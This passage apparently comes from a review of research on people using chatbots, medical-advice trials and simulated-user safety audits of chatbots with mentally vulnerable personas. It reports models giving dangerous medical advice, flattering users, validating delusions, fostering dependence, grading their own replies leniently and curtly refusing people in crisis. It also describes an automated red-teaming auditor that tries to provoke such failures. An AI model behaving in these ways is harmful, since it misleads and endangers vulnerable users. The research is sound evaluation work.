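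Conversation also corrected errors. People using a model sometimes got questions right that the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the user the correct answer. In some others, users noticed a mistake and chose the right option themselves, especially with Llama. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Most of these corrections probably came from the model. In one pilot, 63 of the 66 answers that people changed from wrong to right matched what the chatbot had told them.

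Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data to find out whether some people are better than others at working with a model. They gave each person i an ability θᵢ for working alone and an ability κᵢ for working with the model. Each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, which changes by γⱼ when the model is available. The probability of a correct answer is then

alone: 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

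with the model: 1 / (1 + exp(−(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)))

Ability with a model did not rank people in the same order as ability alone, which suggests that working with a model takes some skill of its own. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to estimate. People whose messages took account of what the model knew did better with it but no better alone. A joint score therefore depends on who took part as well as on the model.

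Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They also report that people using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, but this result depends on how the model alone was tested. Their figures for the models alone, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, match ChatBench's letter-only scores. In free text, the models averaged about 87% and 64% over all 396 questions. People using GPT-4o in the direct-to-AI condition reached about 78%, which is above GPT-4o's letter-only score but below its free-text score.

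### A simulator trained on the conversations

Because studies with people are expensive, Chang and colleagues tested whether a simulated user could predict the joint scores. Their simulator, a version of GPT-4o, receives a benchmark question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or, if the conversation has settled the question, submits the letter of its answer.

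Chang and colleagues trained the simulator on the real conversations. A conversation with k user messages yields k + 1 training examples, one for each message given what came before and one for the person's final answer. The simulator therefore learned from people's wrong answers as well as their wording. They used conversations about 237 questions for training and had the simulator hold ten new conversations on each of the other 159. They then compared the results with real joint accuracy on the questions that at least five people had answered.

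| Predictor of joint accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error in points, GPT-4o | Average error in points, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before training, the simulator's results correlated less closely with people's results than those of the free-text test, which involves no user. The simulator's main fault was that it rarely made human mistakes, so it overestimated how well people would do. Training raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama, giving the simulator a clear advantage over free-text scoring for GPT-4o but only a small one for Llama. The test questions were new to the simulator, but the subjects and both target models were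 the same as in training, so the result does not show that the simulator could predict how people would do with a new model.

### A trial of medical advice

ChatBench gave people a fully worded question with four possible answers, but someone who feels ill has neither the question nor the options. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom a description of a patient and asked them to act as though they had the symptoms.

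Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. Software randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

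Given the full descriptions, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these participants on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one, but the differences in choosing the right action were not significant. The abstract describes both of the participants' results as no better than the control group's, which is accurate for the course of action but understates the control group's advantage on conditions.

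The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate how much conversation reduces accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice between five courses of action does not have this problem, and accuracy still fell by about 12 points or more. Neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people with a search engine.

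### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had suggested, which allowed them to separate two losses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The columns differ because of what happened before the user received a suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors interview patients because patients do not know which details matter, but these models often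 answered without asking any questions.

The models caused some of the loss. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but the first participant's symptoms were serious enough to make the advice to rest dangerous. Another conversation included part of an American telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

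The other loss occurred after the model suggested a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in about two thirds of conversations or more, but participants named one in barely a third of their answers. Even if every correct answer came from the model, about half of its correct suggestions never reached the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants submitted, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

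In ChatBench, by contrast, most errors on questions that GPT-4o could solve came from conversations in which the model never gave the right answer. ChatBench users could check a reply against four answer options, whereas participants in the medical trial had to decide for themselves which of several plausible illnesses to take seriously.

### Why benchmarks and simulated patients failed to predict the result

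Bean and colleagues tested whether a medical benchmark would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that concerned the same conditions as the ten scenarios. If exam questions predict how well people do with a model, its users should do better on scenarios where it scores higher on the matching questions. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question supplies the relevant findings and a list of possible answers, so it tests medical knowledge, which the models had, but not the exchange of information between user and model, where the errors arose.

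For the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. In each of 300 conversations, it received a scenario, asked one of the three models for help and answered the same two questions as the human participants. These simulated patients did unrealistically well, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while human participants varied.

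To see whether the simulation could at least be used to identify the harder scenarios, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rise point for point with simulated ones, and a slope of 0 that simulated scores don't help predict human ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but they agree with ChatBench's result for its untrained simulator. The simulated patient was told to use lay language and pretend to have no medical knowledge, but it had never learned from real conversations what people leave out or disregard. These two studies are not enough to judge how faithful simulated users are in general.

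### Newer models and better follow-up questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the three they tested. ChatBench also used models from 2024. In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that chatbots "still make terrible doctors", a stronger claim than data on models that old can support. They are more careful in the article, where they expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would benefit.

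The transcripts suggest that it might help if the model asked more questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs begin after someone has already stated the problem well, so they omit the work of finding out what the problem is. That work matters a great deal in medicine. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited in the article, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

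*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on a large scale. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 Americans described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots, all based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One responded much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, either with a doctor's standard questions or with questions the model chose. The study counted a chatbot as correct if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. The standard questions did not work significantly better than those the model chose.

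This is good evidence that a model can recover much of what users fail to volunteer. It does not address the other loss in the medical trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and never asked participants which diagnosis they believed. Their study also had no group without a chatbot, and only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis. But its participants had real medical conditions, while Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out a description.

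Clinicians who read the same transcripts produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions of their own. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models both questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for the models, and needed about 40% fewer turns. The cases and models differed from those in the Fitbit study, but the two results are compatible if models are better at interpreting a completed interview than at conducting one.

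Users also have to notice that the model has asked them something. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a chatbot that seeks context before settling on an answer. In an early version, the questions appeared within long replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant described them as "just rhetorical questions". The researchers then moved the answer to a separate column and kept the questions in the main conversation. When 130 people discussed their own health concerns with this version and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, they rated the new version as more helpful and more relevant to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Because the model and the screen layout changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The researchers also measured satisfaction without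 checking whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion.

### Task success and other effects on people

The three-condition design measures no effect on people other than whether they give the right answer. People's opinion of a model can differ from how much it helped them, as in Lee and colleagues' crossword task. In Bean and colleagues' closing survey, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming medical conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

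The design also needs questions with an agreed answer. Doctors can agree on whether a headache calls for an ambulance, but there is no correct level of anxiety for someone to feel after discussing it with a chatbot for an hour. A participant who picks the right course of action counts as a success even if the conversation leaves them frightened or convinced that they no longer need a doctor. Researchers have to measure such changes in feeling and belief directly, in controlled experiments. To detect effects that build up over weeks, they also need far more time than the roughly 25 minutes ChatBench's participants spent on the task.

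## How a test with a simulated user works

Besides predicting how well people answer questions with a model's help, simulated users can stand in for people in conversations that would be unethical to arrange, such as one in which a person in a manic episode asks a chatbot whether to stop taking medication. No answer key exists for such a conversation, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. The test usually runs as follows:

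1. The evaluator writes a persona for the simulated user, along with an aim to pursue without stating it.
2. The language model playing the user plans its approach and writes a message.
3. The software sends the message to the target model and collects the reply.
4. The simulated user receives the reply and writes the next message. The exchange continues until a stopping rule ends it.
5. An automated judge scores each turn and the whole conversation.

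Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to mental health in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Their test, SIM-VAIL, produced 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chat models. They have published the instructions, conversations and scores.

### The persona and the hidden aim

Three clinical psychiatrists developed the personas around five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis (here, seeing threats or hidden meaning in neutral events), mania (elevated mood, urgency and little sleep), obsessive-compulsive disorder, or OCD (intrusive thoughts and rituals to relieve doubt), and insecure attachment (fear of abandonment). They combined each vulnerability with six intents.

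| Intent | What the simulated user tries to obtain |
|---|---|
| Belief validation | Agreement with a distorted belief |
| Risky action | Approval of a rash or dangerous decision, or help with it |
| Reassurance and avoidance | Quick relief from worry, or permission to avoid its cause |
| Dependence | A close, exclusive bond with the model |
| Minimisation | Agreement that warning signs are harmless |
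| Glorification | Admiration for suffering or for an extreme state of mind |

The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* gives a separate paragraph of instructions for each of the 30 combinations. For OCD with reassurance, the simulated user asks for a guarantee that a feared event will not happen, and asks again whenever doubt returns. For mania with minimisation, the simulated user describes concern from friends or clinicians as an overreaction to ordinary ambition.

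General instructions require the simulated user to stay in character, never to reveal the aim and never to ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime. Because of the last rule, a model that fails has responded badly to someone whose messages only hint at the problem, rather than simply complied with a forbidden request, which a static test could have caught.

### The conversation and its stopping rule

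Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the conversations with Petri, an open-source tool for testing models over many turns. An auditor model plays the user, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the conversation. The auditor can also rewind a conversation, simulate the output of software tools, or supply the opening words of the target's reply.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in SIM-VAIL. It received the profile and instructions to plan messages that fitted the persona and were likely to cause a safety failure. SIM-VAIL is therefore an automated form of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Human red teamers can also adapt to each reply, but their work is slow and hard to standardise.

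Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the auditor judged that the target had failed or that the interaction was complete. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every combination of five vulnerabilities, six intents and nine target models three times, because a model's replies vary from run to run. This produced 810 conversations with 6,329 turns in total and a median of eight turns per conversation.

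This stopping rule could distort the results, since a conversation that ends at its worst moment gives the target no chance to recover. To check, Weilnhammer and colleagues took 766 conversations that had ended early and continued them to ten turns. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.93. An early end did not always mean that the target had failed, since even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest target, at least half of the conversations must have ended before the tenth turn.

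### Scoring the turns and the conversation

Claude Opus 4.5 judged whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged single turns, on scales from 1 to 10. Opus 4.5 also had to justify its ratings and quote supporting passages. The psychiatrists had selected 13 of the 39 scales in advance as relevant to mental health. Two of these rate overall concerning behaviour and therapeutic quality. The others cover specific risks, including a poor response to self-harm, sycophancy, support for distorted beliefs or risky actions, repeated reassurance, encouragement of dependence, and stigma. Most of the remaining 26 scales check for other problems, such as a malfunctioning auditor or a target that has detected the test.

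When scoring a turn, the judge was given only the user's message and the reply to it. A rise in turn scores therefore means that the replies themselves became more concerning, and cannot be an effect of the judge reading a longer transcript. But turn scores miss replies that are harmful only because of what came before, such as the tenth reassurance about the same fear. The scores for whole conversations do take this context into account, and the two kinds of score correlated at 0.87.

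### Differences between users and between models

Concerning behaviour was most pronounced with psychosis and mania, intermediate with depression and insecure attachment, and least pronounced with OCD. Among the simulated users' intents, glorification, dependence and risky action led to the worst replies, and reassurance to the least concerning ones. OCD profiles generally drew low scores for concerning behaviour, except when the simulated user sought dependence or help with a risky action, which for OCD meant refining the rituals.

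As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents. The models' replies to these users were significantly less concerning, and the researchers conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. However, the healthy users also brought milder problems, such as a difficult email they kept postponing, so the models had less opportunity to do harm. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the user's vulnerability from the effect of the problem discussed.

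Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for concerning behaviour, 1.02, where 1 is the minimum. GPT-5 was next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. Some models' behaviour varied much more with the user's condition than others'. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other models when the simulated user had OCD, but far worse when the user had mania. A company choosing a model for a particular group of users would therefore need the scores for that group as well as the overall ranking. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking does not describe current products.

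Claude models had played the user and judged the conversations, which might have favoured a Claude target. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 received in the original test. They did not retest the other targets, so the result supports Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead but does not provide a second ranking.

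### How risk changed over the turns

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. To look for typical patterns, Weilnhammer and colleagues represented each conversation as a list of ten turn scores, repeating the last score if the conversation had ended early. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar lists into four types:

- *Low risk:* scores hardly rose at all.
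- *Gradual escalation:* scores climbed over successive turns.
- *Early escalation:* scores rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- *Recovery:* scores rose and then fell.

The four types are not sharply distinct. The silhouette width, a measure of how well clusters are separated, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.323 for four clusters and 0.305 for three, so four was only slightly better than the nearest alternative. When the researchers used the conversations they had extended to ten turns, 83.5% kept their original type.

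### One main dimension of risk and several smaller ones

Thirteen scores for each conversation raise the question of how many different things the judge is measuring. Principal component analysis addresses this by combining the scores into a few new ones. If z₁ to z₁₃ are a conversation's scores on a common scale, the first component is a weighted sum

PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₃z₁₃

with weights that make this sum vary as much as possible between conversations. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

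The first component, which accounted for 62.4% of the variation, runs from good therapeutic quality to concerning behaviour, sycophancy and support for distorted beliefs and risky actions. Its correlation with the single score for concerning behaviour was 0.97. The second component, which accounted for 8.5%, separates dependence, avoidance and repeated reassurance from stigma and harm to other people. Conversations with depressed, obsessive-compulsive or insecurely attached users tended towards the first group of harms, and those with manic or psychotic users towards the second.

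Weilnhammer and colleagues emphasise that risk has several dimensions and reducing one could increase another. A model trained to show more empathy might give less help with harmful plans but encourage more dependence. Their data also support a simpler reading, since one number captures most of the differences between conversations. Some of this overlap between dimensions may come from the judge model, which may rate an alarming conversation higher on all of them. The smaller components still help in deciding what to fix, since two models with the same overall score may need different corrections.

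### How ordinary support can feed a vulnerability

SIM-VAIL is named after the "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", which Weilnhammer and colleagues propose as an explanation for these patterns. Developers train models to be supportive, and in most conversations reassurance and validation do no harm. With some users, however, this support can strengthen the psychological process that maintains their illness.

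For example, a person with OCD who is afraid they left the stove on might ask the chatbot whether the house is safe. The chatbot says it is, and the anxiety subsides. Because asking brought relief, the person learns to ask again the next time they have doubts, and they don't learn to tolerate uncertainty. When a person with depression feels exhausted, the chatbot might agree that they should cancel their plans. The person then becomes more isolated and has more reason to stay at home.

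The differences between profiles fit this explanation, because the same intent led to different risks depending on the simulated user's vulnerability. But the combination of OCD and reassurance, the textbook case of such a loop, was not among those that drew the worst replies. In the peer review file of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a reviewer pointed out that most people who know nothing about OCD would also offer reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied that chatbots should meet a higher standard because they are available at all hours to very many people, who may see them as authoritative.

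Another reviewer objected that rising scores do not prove a loop. A model might get worse over any conversation about a mental health crisis, whatever the user wrote. To show a loop, the researchers had to change one side's messages and see whether the other side changed too.

### Rewriting one message and rerunning the conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues added two experiments in response. Both begin at the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. Each experiment splits the conversation there into two branches, with everything before that point identical, and changes one message in one branch. The researchers excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had produced only two suitable conversations. The number of conversations is 518 in the methods section but 482 in the results figure.

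In one experiment, they rewrote the user message just before the concerning reply. The new version kept the person's voice but expressed more doubt, more openness to help and less pressure on the model. The target model then replied afresh to both the original and the rewritten message. If sᵢ is the score of the new reply in conversation i, the effect of the rewriting is the average over all conversations of

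dᵢ = sᵢ(rewritten) − sᵢ(original)

The average was clearly negative, meaning that replies to the calmer message were less concerning on average. The model's replies therefore depended on what the user wrote, and escalation was not inevitable.

The researchers generated a new reply to the original message, even though one already existed, because they had selected the existing reply for its high score. A second attempt would probably have scored lower by chance alone. Both branches contain a new reply, so this effect cancels out.

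In the other experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. The simulated user and the target then continued both branches for five turns. According to the peer review file, the target's later replies in the branch with the safer reply scored 0.68, 0.74, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. Changing a single reply made the following ones only slightly safer. The effect seemed to weaken by the fifth turn, although the decline was not statistically significant.

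Luthra's corrections in delusional conversations wore off within a few turns, perhaps because the model's earlier endorsements remained in its input. Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the first strongly concerning reply from the history, and the benefit was still detectable for five turns. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and measures, but it favours the safeguard that Weilnhammer and colleagues propose, a program that detects a risky reply and has it rewritten before the user sees it.

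Both experiments support causal claims because the branches share the same history, models and instructions. They differ only in one message, apart from random variation, which largely averages out over hundreds of conversations. The experiments show that the target model's replies depend on the user's last message and on the model's own earlier reply. They do not show the remaining part of the loop, which is how a reply changes a person.

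In an exploratory analysis, the simulated user pressed its aim slightly less after the safer reply, by 0.12 points. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the reviewers that this difference is hard to interpret because the simulated user had instructions to keep pushing. A person with the same vulnerability might calm down, leave or become angry.

### How well the scores held up

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the judge in several ways. GPT-5.2 scored all 810 conversations again, and its scores on the main dimension of risk correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording the judge's instructions made almost no difference. They also told Grok 4 to write very good and very bad replies for each scale. When the judge was given one of each, it rated the bad reply as worse, typically about 98% of the time.

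The results were also fairly stable across repeated conversations between the same profile and the same model. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly, was 0.75 for a single conversation and 0.9 for the average of three.

The comparison with clinicians was less clear-cut. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of single turns without knowing which model had replied or how the judge had scored the reply. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two doctors rating the same turn agreed at only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician, but this is a low standard because the clinicians agreed so little among themselves. The doctors who named a specialty were mostly general practitioners, and none is listed as a psychiatrist. Agreement with the judge was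 better for whole conversations, at 0.73, but the only rater was Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who had helped to write the profiles.

The doctors also rated 80% of the user messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and 1% as clearly artificial. They saw one message at a time, so the ratings do not show whether a real person would have continued the conversation in the same way. Finding that out requires comparing how simulated and real users behave.

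In a further check, four of the target models judged the conversations, and each gave its own replies lower scores for concerning behaviour than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. This bias was 1.76 points for Grok 4 but only 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored the whole conversations in the main analysis, was not a target. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns, including its own, so the scores for its own turns may be slightly too favourable. Weilnhammer and colleagues write that their main judges were not among the targets, which is incorrect for Sonnet 4.5.

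### What the results can be used for

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that 30 profiles cannot represent the variety of real patients, who differ in age, culture, education and language. They describe the simulated users as approximations that are not calibrated to real people. They also tested the models through the API, not in the consumer apps. Ten turns are few compared with the thousands of messages some users have exchanged with a chatbot.

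The SIM-VAIL researchers describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning that a complete survey of conversations would find more problems. Such a survey might find more kinds of problems, but it would not necessarily find them more often, because the auditor was actively looking for failures and most people with depression do not plan their messages to provoke one. In its announcement of the study, the University of Oxford warns against using the results to estimate how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use. SIM-VAIL is better suited to locating weaknesses and checking whether a new version has fixed them.

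The senior author works for Microsoft, which paid for the doctors' ratings and whose own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine targets.

### Simulated patients with a changing state of mind

SIM-VAIL scores the model's behaviour but does not record how the simulated user feels. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tried to include the patient's side. They created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five types of patient from a large American survey with three stages of readiness to change. Each patient then had therapy sessions with AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

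Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients and kept track of ten psychological states on scales from 1 to 5, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in being able to stop drinking. After each message from the AI therapist, it worked through five steps:

1. It interpreted the message in light of the patient's beliefs and history.
2. It updated the ten states.
3. It wrote a short explanation of the change.
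4. It chose a way for the patient to cope, such as changing the subject.
5. It wrote the patient's reply.

Suppose the AI therapist recommends giving up alcohol completely. A patient who believes they are beyond help might take this as an impossible demand, and Gemini might raise the patient's hopelessness from 4 to 5. A more confident patient could feel relieved by the same advice. Steenstra and colleagues treat such increases as warning signs to examine in context. They do not count every increase as harm, because good therapy can also be painful for a while.

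The simulation also continues between sessions. Before each session, the simulated patient completes a questionnaire about recovery. During the session, an automated judge looks for signs of immediate danger and checks whether the AI therapist asks about the danger, tries to reduce it, recommends emergency services and seeks human help. Afterwards, the patient rates the relationship with the therapist. A language model then writes a journal of the patient's following week, updates the ten states and decides whether anything bad has happened, such as a relapse or dropping out of treatment. These results carry over into the next session.

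Over 369 sessions, Steenstra and colleagues found AI systems that endorsed patients' delusions or failed to reduce the risk of suicide. The transcripts can establish these failures because they record what the systems wrote. **But a change in a simulated patient is a model's prediction, not a measured effect.** When hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, Gemini has predicted that a person who fits the patient's description would feel more hopeless. Only data from real patients could show whether that prediction is right.

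The checks by Steenstra and colleagues do not close this gap. The researchers had the simulated patients complete standard clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the characteristics they had assigned. The correlation for the severity of alcohol problems was 0.997, but the instructions had already given the model those characteristics, so the close match shows only that it could express them consistently. Nine psychology professionals and graduate students in psychology or nursing also reviewed a sample of 30 first sessions. They rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 overall, and at 3.47 on whether someone could mistake them for real patients. They rated the journals and bad events of the following week higher, at 4.27. That rating measures plausibility, and a relapse and a quiet week might both be plausible after the same session.

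Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers who act as patients cannot reveal gradual harm, because the conversation does not truly affect them. The same objection applies to a simulated patient. However, the simulation adds an explicit prediction after every message, with a reason for it, and researchers could later compare these predictions with the reactions of real patients.

### Personas based on documented cases

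The SIM-VAIL profiles come from clinical theory, and Steenstra and colleagues based their simulated patients on survey data. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Some of the accounts come from lawsuits or relatives, so the chatbot's role in those cases is alleged but not established.

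GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done and what had happened to the person in each of the 18 cases. For each case, it then wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age group, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios (18 × 24 × 5). It also wrote all the user's messages for every scenario in advance, following clinical models that divide a condition into three to five stages, from early signs to an acute crisis.

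The software sent these messages one at a time, in sequence, to four models: GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classified replies as improving the situation if they made further harm less likely, worsening it if they made harm more likely, and neutral if they did neither. Of the replies it classified, 53% improved the situation, 37% worsened it and 10% were neutral. The table shows the percentage of replies that improved the situation at each stage.

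| Stage | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (early signs) | 76.4 | 44.3 | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 53.9 | 44.3 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 63.7 | 46.1 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 93.0 | 67.8 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| 5 (homicide only) | 92.1 | 51.1 | 21.8 | 7.2 |

For Gemma and Llama, the drop at stage 5 mainly reflects a change of subject. Only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, and the models did poorly on homicide throughout. Gemma's replies improved the situation in 51.1% of turns at stage 5, compared with 37.8% of all homicide turns. Llama's did so in 21.8% at stage 5, close to its 23.6% for homicide overall. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign that safety training fails in the most extreme situations.

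The models handled depression best, and homicide and addiction worst. The addiction scenarios include emotional reliance on a chatbot, which some replies encouraged by presenting the model as a constant companion. Other common failures were treating signs of suicide risk as everyday matters, praising aggression as self-assertion and celebrating restricted eating. A refusal could also count as harmful, since Llama sometimes answered a person in crisis with one sentence declining to help and offered no other source of support.

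Replies were less likely to improve the situation for elderly users than for other adults, and more likely to improve it for users with low or middle incomes than for wealthy ones. The choice of model made far more difference than any of these characteristics.

This design has two weaknesses that SIM-VAIL avoids. First, GPT-5 had written the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user could not react. Even if a target's reply would have persuaded the user to call a doctor, the next message still described a worsening crisis. The test is therefore not dynamic in the sense used here, although each target did receive its own earlier replies as input. Second, the judge received a description of the scenario that included the expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. Knowing the expected harm may have led it to rate ambiguous replies more harshly. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage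 over the other targets, because it had written the scenarios and messages and a related model was the judge.

In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, but in the staged scenarios three of the four models improved steadily over the first four stages. The scripts probably explain much of the difference. SIM-VAIL's simulated user adapts to each reply and keeps the problem implicit, while the messages in the staged scenarios become more openly alarming, which makes the danger easier to recognise. The way the evaluator writes the user thus partly determines whether a model appears to get better or worse during a conversation.

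## How far simulated users and automated judges can be trusted

A test with a simulated user also relies on an automated judge, and an error in either can change a model's score without any change in how the model treats the public. Most direct comparisons of simulated users with people come from customer service, where it is easier to tell whether a conversation succeeded than in mental health.

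A simulated user can be judged by three increasingly demanding standards. First, its messages should read as though a person wrote them. Second, its behaviour over many conversations should match that of real users, including how much they reveal, how they react to mistakes and how much they differ from one another. Third, the target model should fail in the same places with the simulated user as it does with real users. A benchmark score depends most directly on the third standard, because a simulated user can seem human and still make the target model's task easier than real users do.

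### Messages that read as human

*PersonaForge* (2026) describes a blind test in which raters read 64 conversations and judged whether each user was a person. Real users produced 16 of the conversations, and three versions of a simulator produced 16 each. The raters' overall accuracy was 51.6%, no better than chance. They judged the user to be a person in 75% of the conversations with real users and 72% of those with the full simulator. But they also did so in 66% and 62% of those with two deliberately weakened versions. With so few conversations per version, the test could hardly distinguish a good simulator from a mediocre one.

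In mental health, clinicians often rate how realistic simulated conversations are. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, warns that it is unclear what clinicians should compare these conversations with. The transcripts they know best probably come from talking therapy, and people usually write to chatbots much more directly. The same doubt applies to the doctors who found most of SIM-VAIL's user messages plausible.

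The newsletter article *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes how the developers of CollabLLM, a writing assistant they had trained with simulated users, compared the simulated users with crowd workers who tried the assistant. The crowd workers wrote shorter and more fragmented messages, changed direction more unexpectedly and expressed more emotion. The difference in emotion is probably the most serious one for a test of psychological effects.

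### Behaviour that matches people's

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a customer service test, with 451 people. They played customers who wanted to change a flight or return an order. The participants and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, a model that can look up and alter bookings. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o playing the customer.

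| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turned each comparison into a similarity score,

similarity = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

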